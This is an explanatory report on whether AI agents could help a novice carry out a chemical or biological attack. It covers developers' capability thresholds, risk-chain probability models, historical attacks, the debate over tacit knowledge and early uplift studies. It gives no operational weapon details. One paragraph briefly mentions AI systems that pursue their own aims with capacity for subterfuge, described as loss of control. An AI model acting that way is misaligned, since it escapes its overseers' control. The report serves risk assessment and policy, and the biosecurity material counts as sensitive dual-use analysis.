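# Could a low-skilled attacker use AI agents to carry out a weapons plot? The threat model and the public evidence

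## What the threat model says

Chemical weapons use toxic substances to harm people, while biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins from living things. Making and using either takes knowledge and practical skill that few people have. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can explain science, plan projects and help work out why an experiment failed. Researchers, governments and the companies have asked whether AI could help someone who wants to do harm overcome their lack of skill. Anthropic first issued its policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023 and had revised it seven times by the end of May 2026.

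A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what means and with what result. The attacker in this one is a novice, meaning a person with at most a basic technical education and no relevant laboratory experience, who uses AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools and, unlike a chatbot, takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes a consumer product of this kind from July 2025. The product combines multi-step research, a web browser that the model operates, a terminal for running code, and access to outside data such as a user's Google Drive.

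### Five claims and four stages

The threat model comes down to five claims:

- Some people intend to carry out a chemical or biological attack but lack the skill.
- AI can supply the missing skill, one task at a time.
- AI agents can join the tasks, carrying the result of one into the next until the whole sequence is complete. This is called chaining.
- Safeguards fail to stop the attacker.
- An attack therefore becomes likelier, or does more harm, than it would without AI.

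Any of these claims could turn out to be false. The evidence on intent comes from history and police work. If very few people want to carry out such an attack, better tools change little. The evidence on whether AI can supply skill comes from tests, most importantly trials with real beginners. Agents might do well on single tasks but still fail to carry a plan from one task to the next. Safeguards include AI companies' filters and account checks, as well as the controls on materials and the police work that existed before AI. The conclusion that attacks become likelier or worse holds only if the other four claims are true of the same attacker at the same time.

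Unlike the other claims, the claim about agents is not essential to the threat model. A novice could join the tasks by hand, putting one question after another to a chatbot, but would have to know what to ask next and notice when an answer is wrong. An agent could also take over part of that work. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, agents can already chain several abilities, including operating biological software and laboratory equipment. Those systems were built to support scientists, so they show that chaining is possible but not that a novice could use it.

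Chaining deserves a claim to itself because a good score on separate tasks is weak evidence about the whole sequence. If a project has ten steps, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and any failure ends the project, the whole succeeds only about 35% of the time. That figure rises to about 90% if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and falls to about 0.1% if each succeeds half the time. In real projects, people can improve these odds by repeating a failed step, but an unnoticed mistake can spoil everything after it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Mythos Preview, describes the relevant processes as prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. For that reason, Anthropic mainly studies whether AI can help people through long, multi-step tasks, and pays less attention to single replies.

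The tasks fall into four broad stages: planning, acquisition, production and release. The attacker settles on an aim and works out what the plot requires, obtains materials and equipment, makes the weapon, and then uses it against people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, has a nearly identical sequence of design, acquisition, production and deployment.

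Evidence about one stage does not carry over to another. Planning mostly involves working with text, while production involves handling physical materials, which depends partly on tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to write down). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier for would-be attackers, though not an absolute one.

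### Why the model does not need superintelligence

In the novice threat model, the AI has to do particular tasks about as well as a trained person would and present the results in a form that a beginner can use. It does not have to discover anything, because the attacker wants a type of weapon that people have made before. This requires much less than superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people at almost everything.

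In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic treats a model as meeting its novice threshold only if it can give "the kind of guidance accessible to a typical expert". OpenAI likewise compares the help it worries about to a conversation with a specialist. That help would be accurate, detailed, hard for an outsider to find online or in manuals, and good enough to help the user solve problems as they arise.

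The threat could therefore become real while AI is still mediocre at many other tasks, so doubts about superintelligence do not rebut it. Exceptional ability in other fields also does not show that the threat is real, because an AI that proves new theorems may still be a poor guide for a beginner in a laboratory.

### Uplift, and three questions that people confuse

Uplift, the central measure in this field, is how much better people do with AI than with the other resources they would have had, usually the internet. Suppose 200 people who have never repaired a clock each get a broken one and a weekend to fix it. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use an AI. If 20 people in the first group and 35 in the second get their clocks running, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a success rate 1.75 times as high. The 35 successes alone would overstate the AI's effect, since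 about 20 of those people would probably have succeeded without it. The result also wouldn't apply to professional clockmakers, who might repair 95 clocks in 100 with or without the AI.

The size of the uplift depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, measures uplift relative to unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic uses the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker than they are now. A trial today would normally give its control group today's internet, where AI is widespread. The same model can therefore show a large uplift against an old baseline and a small one against a new baseline. Both figures can be right, because the first reflects how far AI as a whole has changed what a novice can do, while the second reflects only what one more model adds.

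Even a well-measured uplift answers only part of what people want to know. Three questions tend to run together in public argument.

A written test can settle whether the AI can answer questions about clock repair. Examiners ask the model the questions and compare its answers with those of clockmakers.

Testing whether a novice can act on the answer requires human participants. Correct instructions are of little use to someone who cannot tell one spring from another, or who does not notice that a step went wrong and carries on to the next.

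Whether AI makes a successful attack more likely depends on how many people try as well as how skilled each one is. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance that an attempt succeeds. AI could raise either figure, for instance by encouraging people who would otherwise have given up. More attempts would also give the authorities more chances to step in. Nobody can test the overall effect by experiment, so any answer has to be inferred from partial evidence.

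A "no" is more informative than a "yes" in this sequence. An AI that cannot answer the relevant questions can hardly help a novice with them, but one that can answer them may or may not be able to help. Under OpenAI's procedure, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

### Two official statements of the model

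A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one that amounts to an official version of the novice threat model.

Anthropic calls its threshold CB-1, for "chemical and biological". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 defines a model as having CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

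OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at the "High" level of its biological and chemical category. A model reaches that level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to "create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what they could have had without the model. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats this wording for the second of its three risk tiers.

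| | Anthropic: CB-1 | OpenAI: High |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | People with a basic background in a relevant technical field |
| What the help makes possible | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Creating a known threat |
| Scale of harm | Catastrophic | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
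| Point of comparison | Tools of 2023 | Tools of 2021 |

The two definitions are similar but differ in scope. CB-1 covers deploying a weapon, while the wording of "High" mentions only creating one, even though the danger OpenAI attaches to it is more frequent attacks by non-state groups. Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.1 summarizes CB-1 more narrowly, as meaningful help for a person with a basic background to "synthesize a known weapon", which leaves out obtaining and deploying one. Neither company's novice is a complete amateur. A biology graduate who has spent many hours in teaching laboratories could fall under both definitions, and would start with more skill than the person most readers picture.

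Both thresholds formalise the claims about skill. They describe what a model can do, not whether anyone wants to misuse it or whether safeguards would stop them. A company that places a model at one of these levels, as both have done with several models, is therefore not predicting an attack. The definitions may also change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would develop its framework further, mainly because of concerns about cybersecurity and control of its own models.

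### Two neighbouring threats

Discussions of AI and weapons often shift from novices to experts who want to develop new weapons. Anthropic's threshold for the expert case is CB-2. In the current wording, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. The assumed user is a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a handful of world-leading specialists.

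Anthropic adopted this wording only in May 2026. The previous version covered models that could give significant help with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 to, for example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In April, Anthropic conceded that many models already met that definition on a very literal reading, because they make almost any team more productive. The new threshold is whether a model can replace people with rare skills, which is a much more demanding standard than speeding up their work.

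Evidence about novices is a poor guide to expert teams, and vice versa, because novices lack ordinary training while expert teams lack rare insight. An AI that saves a specialist weeks of reading may do little for a beginner who cannot judge its suggestions. The likely actors also differ. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a United States intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes, which already employ trained staff. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, Anthropic's assessment now concentrates on experts because the company already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic backgrounds. Anthropic's newest test results are therefore less direct evidence about novices than its older ones.

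A model reaches OpenAI's equivalent level, "Critical", if it either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or, once connected to tools and equipment, can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. The second condition is also the extreme case of the novice threat model, because the user's skill would no longer matter if agents could do all the technical work. A novice with AI agents may therefore belong under "High" or "Critical" on OpenAI's scale, depending on how much the agents do unaided.

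The other related threat is an AI that pursues its own aims. Anthropic assesses this under a separate threat model, which covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. OpenAI classifies it as "loss of control". In the novice case, the user intends the harm and the AI does what the user asks. An AI that always followed its user's instructions would therefore not be a rogue system, but a malicious user could still misuse it.

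### Why most of the evidence concerns biology

Public research on the novice threat model is mostly about biology, with some work on chemistry and very little on nuclear weapons or radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. OpenAI tests biological capabilities first because it considers the worst biological threats graver than the worst chemical ones, and it uses the results as indicators for the combined biological and chemical category. A "High" rating in that category may therefore rest on biological tests alone and be weak evidence about chemical capabilities.

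Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview more extensively for biological risks than for chemical ones. Two specialists in defence against chemical weapons probed the model, while the biological tests included expert probing, two uplift trials and a set of automated tests. The card for Mythos 5 adds a chemical trial with ten participants, seven using the model and three using only the internet. Because all ten held doctorates in chemistry, the trial cannot show what a novice could do.

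Secrecy, as well as priority, limits public research on nuclear weapons risks. OpenAI argues that much of the necessary information is classified, that material and equipment present large physical barriers, and that researchers cannot fully study the subject outside classified settings. Its *Preparedness Framework* therefore lists nuclear and radiological threats only as a research category, which has no formal threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI's secrecy argument fits nuclear weapons better than radiological ones, for which it offers no separate explanation. Governments may hold relevant unreleased studies, so the thin public record is not a reliable guide to the size of the risk.

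## What reasoning and past attacks suggest

Before chatbots could help anyone, researchers were asking whether biological attackers were more likely to be amateurs or experts. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compared the many people who have few resources with the small number who have a lot. It used a risk chain, a list of all the steps an attacker must complete to get from intention to release.

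### The risk chain

If the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

Here N is the number of steps. Sandberg and Nelson assume that an attacker's chance of success at each step rises with their "power" along an S-shaped curve, so it stays low for weak attackers, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for strong ones. They also assume that power follows a power law, so weak attackers vastly outnumber strong ones.

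The two assumptions have opposite effects, and the number of steps determines which effect is larger. Suppose that for every strong attacker, who has a 95% chance of success at each step, there are 1,000 weak ones who have a 50% chance. In a chain of three steps, the weak attackers would achieve 125 successes on average and the strong one fewer than one. With ten steps, the figures are about 1.0 and 0.6. With fifteen, they are 0.03 and 0.46, so the strong attacker is much more likely to be the culprit. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same conclusion more generally. They would expect a powerful perpetrator if an attack happened, but weaker attackers quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of necessary steps falls. An AI agent that completed several steps on its own would shorten the chain for a novice.

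The S-shaped curve also explains why a ratio can be misleading. Someone whose chance at each of four steps rises from 2% to 5% becomes about 39 times as likely to succeed at all four, but would still do so only about six times in a million. Someone whose chance at each step rises from 50% to 73% becomes only 4.5 times as likely to succeed, but would now succeed 28% of the time.

In an invented plot with four stages, A to D, the attacker's chances of getting through each stage are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. (The letters do not stand for planning, acquisition or any other real stage.) The chance of getting through all four is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or three in a thousand. If AI raises A to 0.9 and B to 0.4 and leaves C and D unchanged, the chance becomes 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0108. The attacker is then 3.6 times as likely to succeed but still fails about 99 times in 100.

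Even an AI that made A and B certain could not raise the overall chance above 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Doubling the chance at any stage doubles the overall chance, but a stage that starts at 0.5 can at most double, while one that starts at 0.1 can rise tenfold. This is why Sandberg and Nelson find that, when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits the attacker most. For the same reason, a large AI gain at one stage may add little to the overall chance.

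#### When the stages are not independent

Real attackers differ in ability, and a person who is good at one stage is often good at the next. Suppose one attacker in ten is capable, with chances of success of 0.95, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.75 at the four stages, while the other nine have chances of 0.45, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25. The average chance at each stage is the same as in the first example, but the average chance of completing the plot is now about 0.026, nearly nine times the original 0.003. The capable tenth accounts for 97% of the successes.

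Multiplying the chances of passing each stage gives the right overall probability only if each number is the chance among attackers who have already passed the earlier stages. Experiments rarely measure this. A trial that recruits beginners for one laboratory task tells us little about the unusual people who would reach that task in a real plot. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) treats systematically accounting for how events depend on each other as part of risk analysis. AI may add another dependence, because an attacker who relies on one model throughout can carry an early misunderstanding into every later stage.

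#### When attackers can try again

Someone with a 0.1 chance at stage C who can make five separate tries has a 0.41 chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁵). That change alone raises the total in the original example from 0.003 to about 0.012, a slightly larger increase than the AI produced. Five tries at every stage would raise the total to 0.22.

These figures overstate the attacker's chances in most circumstances. A person who failed because they didn't understand the task will probably fail again for the same reason, and attackers won't notice some failures. Each try also takes time and money and gives the police another chance to catch them. If every failed try at C carried a one-in-ten risk of arrest, five tries would succeed 34% of the time instead of 41%. Still, persistence can matter as much as skill, and AI might help an attacker persist by explaining what went wrong.

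#### When more people try

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which covers cyberattacks, separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes, because AI could raise either. The distinction is useful for weapons plots too. With ten attempts a year and a success rate of 0.003, one attack would succeed about every 33 years. If the rate rose to 0.0108, one would succeed about every nine years. If AI also drew in 20 more attackers a year with the same chance of success, the interval would fall to about three years. But if the newcomers had a tenth of that chance, it would fall only from nine years to eight. The number of people AI draws in is therefore of little use for estimating the risk without some idea of how able they are.

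In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a chain of this kind with real quantities instead of letters. It covers lone attackers and very small groups who set out to cause an epidemic. Its six parameters are the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would still stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

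Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps attackers plan. Without further safeguards, the estimated annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% ranges are wide and overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% without this help and 0.15% to 13% with it.

In this scenario, the estimated number of people able to carry out the work grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly able people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. Righetti assumes about 0.3 attempts a year per million able people among specialists with doctorates in laboratory biology, and 0.03 among science graduates, rising to 0.06 with AI. These rates are too small to observe, and the estimated risk is directly proportional to them. The exercise is mostly useful for identifying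 which assumptions people disagree about when they disagree about the total risk.

### Past attacks

Past attacks provide little data for better estimates. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Cybercrime analysts, by contrast, have a huge sample of successful and failed attacks.

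The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult of the 1990s, seems to be the strongest evidence against the novice threat model. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on laboratory skill, that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. When its members released what they believed to be a biological weapon in Tokyo, nobody was harmed. But the cult's 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and severely injured 50, by Transformer's count. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher whom Transformer interviewed, thinks that poor planning of the release kept the toll far below what it might have been.

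In *War on the Rocks* in November 2026, Eleonora Marshall and Antonia Juelich challenged the inference that an amateur with a chatbot has little hope of making a biological weapon work because Aum, with all its money and staff, could not. *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and Bioterrorism"; Ovchinsky, 2026) summarises their article. They say security officials often cite Aum as proof that people exaggerate the danger, but reply that the cult's educated members did not necessarily have the particular knowledge the task demanded. Drawing on research by Richard Danzig and colleagues and on interviews with former members, they add that Aum's secrecy and internal structure kept it from using the knowledge it did have.

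Their reply weakens the sceptical reading of Aum but doesn't reverse it. If Aum failed because it lacked expertise and was badly organised, AI might supply some of the expertise, and a lone attacker would have no rival factions to manage. But that attacker would also lack colleagues, laboratory staff and a billion dollars. One reader of Olvera's essay objected that Aum was exceptionally incompetent and pointed to a group in Oregon whose simpler, more methodical attack in 1984 made about 750 people ill but killed nobody. One organisation's mistakes are weak evidence for a general rule in either direction.

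The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five people, more than any other biological attack in the country's modern history. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone in sending them. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

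If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert with years of training and legitimate access to a specialised laboratory. This fits Sandberg and Nelson's expectation of a powerful perpetrator, but one case cannot confirm it. The letters are also relevant to a separate worry about insiders, whom AI would help in other ways, if at all. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports discussions with Swiss scientists from more than 30 institutes. Most of them rated deliberate misuse as a very low risk compared with other criminal and terrorist threats, and the letters were the only large-scale misuse of research they could name.

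Later terrorists did no better. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) finds that, after the attacks of September 2001, terrorists only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality, although the American government was preoccupied with weapons of mass destruction. Its full title still mentions "the possibility of a dystopian future" alongside "a history of hype".

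#### What a quiet record can and cannot rule out

No private group has ever killed thousands of people with a biological weapon. If the true risk had been 1% a year, the chance of no such attack in the last 50 years would have been about 60%. Even at 6% a year, it would have been about one in 22. The record is therefore evidence against claims that such attacks were already likely, but we can't use it to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. It is compatible with Righetti's starting estimate of 0.15% a year and with estimates several times higher or lower. Nearly all of those 50 years also passed before capable AI existed.

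Why there have been so few attacks matters more than how long that has been the case. One explanation is that hardly anyone wants to carry one out. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Batalis concludes that people with the skills for an attack do not necessarily want to commit one. *How I Think About Catastrophic Biological Risk, Part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues the opposite, that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe but technical limits have held them back.

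AI matters far more if attacks are rare because people lack the skill than if they are rare because few people want to carry them out, since AI changes what people can do more than what they want. The figures on doctorates cannot settle which explanation is right. They show that people who complete a long scientific training rarely become attackers, but that may not be true of everyone else. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI will give ability to malicious people who are otherwise average. The wish to kill and the skill to do it have tended not to occur in the same person, and AI could break that pattern. The argument is coherent, but it needs an estimate of how many such people would choose a biological or chemical weapon over the simpler means they already have, and the historical record provides almost no evidence on that.

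Earlier predictions that amateurs would make biological weapons failed, which is a reason for some caution about similar predictions for AI. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) lists as a myth the idea that amateur biologists would put dangerous knowledge and tools within terrorists' reach. It traces the idea to a 2003 article that said home molecular laboratories were coming, and a 2008 article that imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage. The claim that a new tool lowers the barriers is therefore an old one, and people who make it about AI should explain why it holds this time. The earlier failures don't make it false, particularly since AI is a different kind of technology.

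Others think the whole debate focuses on the wrong threats. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses chemical weapons in Ukraine. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain paper, who say that AI companies focus too much on a lone attacker with a virus and neglect states and terrorist groups. This argument is about priorities, since the novice threat could be real and still deserve less attention than it gets.

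### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about novices comes down to tacit knowledge. People who regard it as a strong barrier reason roughly as follows:

- Technical information has been public for decades, so a lack of it is not what stops attackers.
- What stops them is practical know-how, and nobody can fully write that down.
- Beginners need long practice, and usually a teacher, to acquire it.
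- AI gives advice in words, so it cannot supply what words leave out.

If all four premises hold, AI leaves the novice about where the internet did. Critics have attacked each of them.

#### Is information the bottleneck?

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published research and found no good evidence that the language models of the time increased biological risk. Their main reason was that getting information is typically only an early step, and an attacker must still make something physical and release it before it can cause harm. Better information may therefore leave the chance of an attack low, because the attacker would still need materials, equipment, training and laboratory access. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They also found no study that connected AI-supplied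 information to success at the later steps, and they called for research on the whole process.

The usual reply is that public information is not the same as usable information. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, told Transformer that typing a question and receiving a synthesised answer is starkly different from searching for the pieces oneself and probably failing.

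Both sides can be right, because AI could make information much easier to use without making the later steps any easier. But the paper by Peppin and colleagues is now dated. They published it in December 2024, studied models far weaker than today's, and expressly declined to draw conclusions about later ones. They also wrote that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible. Their call for evidence about the whole chain of steps has held up better than their conclusions about the models.

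#### Can know-how be put into words?

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. Instead of treating tacit knowledge as a single mysterious thing, they propose breaking a technical project into its "elements of success", many of which they say a language model can describe. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post on their report, points out that knowledge is by definition no longer tacit once somebody has put it into words.

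Götting also suggests that people may call some knowledge tacit only because no one can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. Part of what looked like a feel for the work may therefore have been a very large amount of information, which a language model can hold.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that this approach succeeds by defining the problem narrowly. Colleagues can put some know-how into words when they talk, but not other kinds, and no single person can have all of it. People have personal skills they may be unaware of, which they pass on by working side by side without either person noticing. A team has collective knowledge that no member fully holds and that tends to be lost when the team breaks up. Organisations have habits of reasoning and ways of arranging work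 that help or prevent learning.

Her best evidence comes from the Soviet biological weapons programme. Designers at a Russian institute sent extensive written protocols and samples to production plants elsewhere, but the staff there could not produce the weapons from them. The plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, took five years to achieve production. The gaps in knowledge closed only when scientists from the institute came to work on site, and adapting the process to local conditions then took three more years of testing. The final product differed from the original design.

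The staff at the Soviet plants were trained and had state support, yet documents alone were not enough for them. This is strong evidence that good instructions don't guarantee success, but it is less clear how far it applies to a small plot using AI. The plants were producing on an industrial scale, which a small plot would not attempt, and their staff could not ask the documents questions. An AI can answer follow-up questions and respond to what a user reports, although it cannot watch the user work in person. The visiting scientists could do both, so the Stepnogorsk case doesn't show whether the staff needed answers, in-person supervision or both.

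#### How long does a beginner need?

SecureBio staff have published their own case against the barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (October 2026), distinguishes three types of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't. "Somatic" knowledge is bodily skill, such as muscle memory. "Communal" knowledge lies in coordinated work between people. But Jia and colleagues think these distinctions matter less for security than which skills a dangerous outcome requires and how hard those skills are to learn.

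Jia and colleagues respond that the skills involved fall on a spectrum from routine work to expert judgement. People can learn routine work by following documented instructions and practising, while expert judgement, such as diagnosing a failure that no manual covers, takes years and usually a mentor. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that critics use one name for both kinds of skill, which makes the routine ones seem out of reach too. They contend that the simplest forms of misuse require only routine skills.

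They argue that ordinary laboratory skill is common, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, an international contest in engineering biological systems. These numbers show that many people can learn such skills, but they are weaker evidence that someone could do so alone and in secret. Students have working equipment, classmates to copy, and an instructor who notices mistakes. A person with a biology degree is also no longer a novice in the sense that matters here.

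Olvera describes biology as a craft learned by apprenticeship, more like plumbing or surgery than like other sciences. Olvera argues that a beginner with a written protocol will often fail without knowing why, because each step involves dozens of small judgements and mistakes compound. The reader who objected to the use of Aum also disputed this, citing experience of working with DNA. The reader wrote that some tasks are exceptionally delicate, but most of the work needs only basic coordination and first-year university knowledge.

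Practising scientists thus disagree about the same laboratory work and the same tools, perhaps partly because they have different tasks in mind. The central question between them is whether the simplest dangerous project needs only routine skill. In public, both sides argue mainly from professional judgement.

#### Has an amateur ever done anything comparable?

Brent and McKelvey cite the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out a bombing in Oslo in 2011. Breivik had no real scientific training and no teacher. Working from material on the internet, he went from first idea to use of the weapon, and he kept notes on his progress. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, the notes show that besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives, adapt to practical constraints and repeatedly deal with unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey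 assert that the work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations involved in handling animal viruses.

The case refutes any claim that only trained people can complete a demanding technical project. Since it happened long before chatbots, it also suggests that motivated, persistent people can accomplish a lot without AI. It is weaker evidence about biological weapons, because Breivik made an explosive, and the claim that the two are comparably difficult is the most disputed one. Olvera points out that stray contamination is usually negligible in chemistry but can multiply in biology. Brent and McKelvey also chose their example because it succeeded. To estimate a probability from it, one would need to know how many would-be bombers with the same ambitions gave up, were caught or never got anything to work.

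#### Can a novice use what AI provides?

Companies once relied on the idea that AI cannot replace hands-on skill when making safety decisions. When OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, it judged that they did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the work needs laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace" (quoted in Peppin and colleagues). OpenAI has since placed models at its "High" level, which is defined by the help a model gives novices.

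Brent and McKelvey tested the premise by discussing a difficult virology task with three 2024 models, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance, and conclude that such models could already help a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Because two specialists held the conversations and judged the answers, the result is evidence of what a model can explain, but it leaves open what a beginner would ask, understand and manage to carry out.

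Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a user without basic knowledge of the field cannot evaluate what the AI provides, and that AI-generated protocols can contain critical errors that only an expert would spot. Even faultless instructions need adapting to local equipment and conditions. The first large test with real beginners, run by the non-profit Active Site, found no significant benefit from AI. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) attributes this result to frequent wrong advice from the models as well as missing tacit knowledge.

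That explanation supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that novices are vulnerable to bad advice. But it also means that some of the apparent protection came from the weakness of mid-2025 models, and developers tend to fix weaknesses such as errors in advice.

#### One skill or a whole programme?

The case against the tacit knowledge barrier is most persuasive for particular laboratory tasks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's remaining objection is that a biological agent is not yet a weapon. Each stage of development requires different expertise, and the stages have to fit together. Both the American and Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination they could not overcome, and both had agents that failed partway through. Secrecy makes it harder to fit the stages together, because people who fear detection cannot learn as openly as a normal research group does. An assessment of only whether a novice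 could make an agent leaves out these difficulties.

Her examples are again state programmes, with aims far beyond those of a small group, but the objection applies to anything that takes more than one kind of skill. Peppin and colleagues make much the same demand from a different starting point. Showing that AI can teach one task, or even each task separately, does not answer the objection. Agents that keep track of a long project might answer it, if they can do so reliably for a person who cannot check their work.

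The sceptics all accept that the barrier could fall. Even the most doubtful biosecurity specialists Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI that had learned from thousands of experiments, would eventually make expertise transferable.

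## Written tests and planning exercises

Researchers have replaced professional judgement with measurement in part of this dispute, using two methods that require no laboratory work. In a question set, a model or a person answers questions whose correct answers the examiners already know. In a planning exercise, people spend hours or days writing a plan or a laboratory protocol, which experts then grade.

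Question sets are cheap, and researchers can put the same questions to every new model. They can also measure uplift by giving the questions to people, some with AI and some without. Planning exercises are closer to a real project because participants must decide what to ask and fit the answers together. They also cost more, so they tend to be small, and the results depend on the graders. Graders usually follow a rubric that gives points for each part of the plan. Some also count critical failures, which are mistakes that would each make the whole plan fail.

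### The studies of 2024

Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an early planning exercise in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Their 36 participants, who ranged from novices to experts, drew up plans for a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and those written with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily explain both. Serious flaws made the plans written with AI extremely unlikely to succeed. The participants used ordinary public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the study measured the models and their safeguards together.

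OpenAI's study of the same year, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, was larger. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology, using a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant either.

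Neither study rules out that the models helped. A trial that splits 50 people evenly into two groups has about a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary), but it would miss an effect of half a standard deviation more often than not. The studies are good evidence that the models of 2023 did not transform people's ability to plan an attack, but weak evidence against a modest benefit. The experts in OpenAI's study also appeared to gain more than the students. If that difference was real, it counts against the idea that AI helps beginners most.

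### Anthropic's trials

In mid-2025, Anthropic was unusual among AI developers in publishing any planning exercises. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six developers it covers. Anthropic has since published a long series of them.

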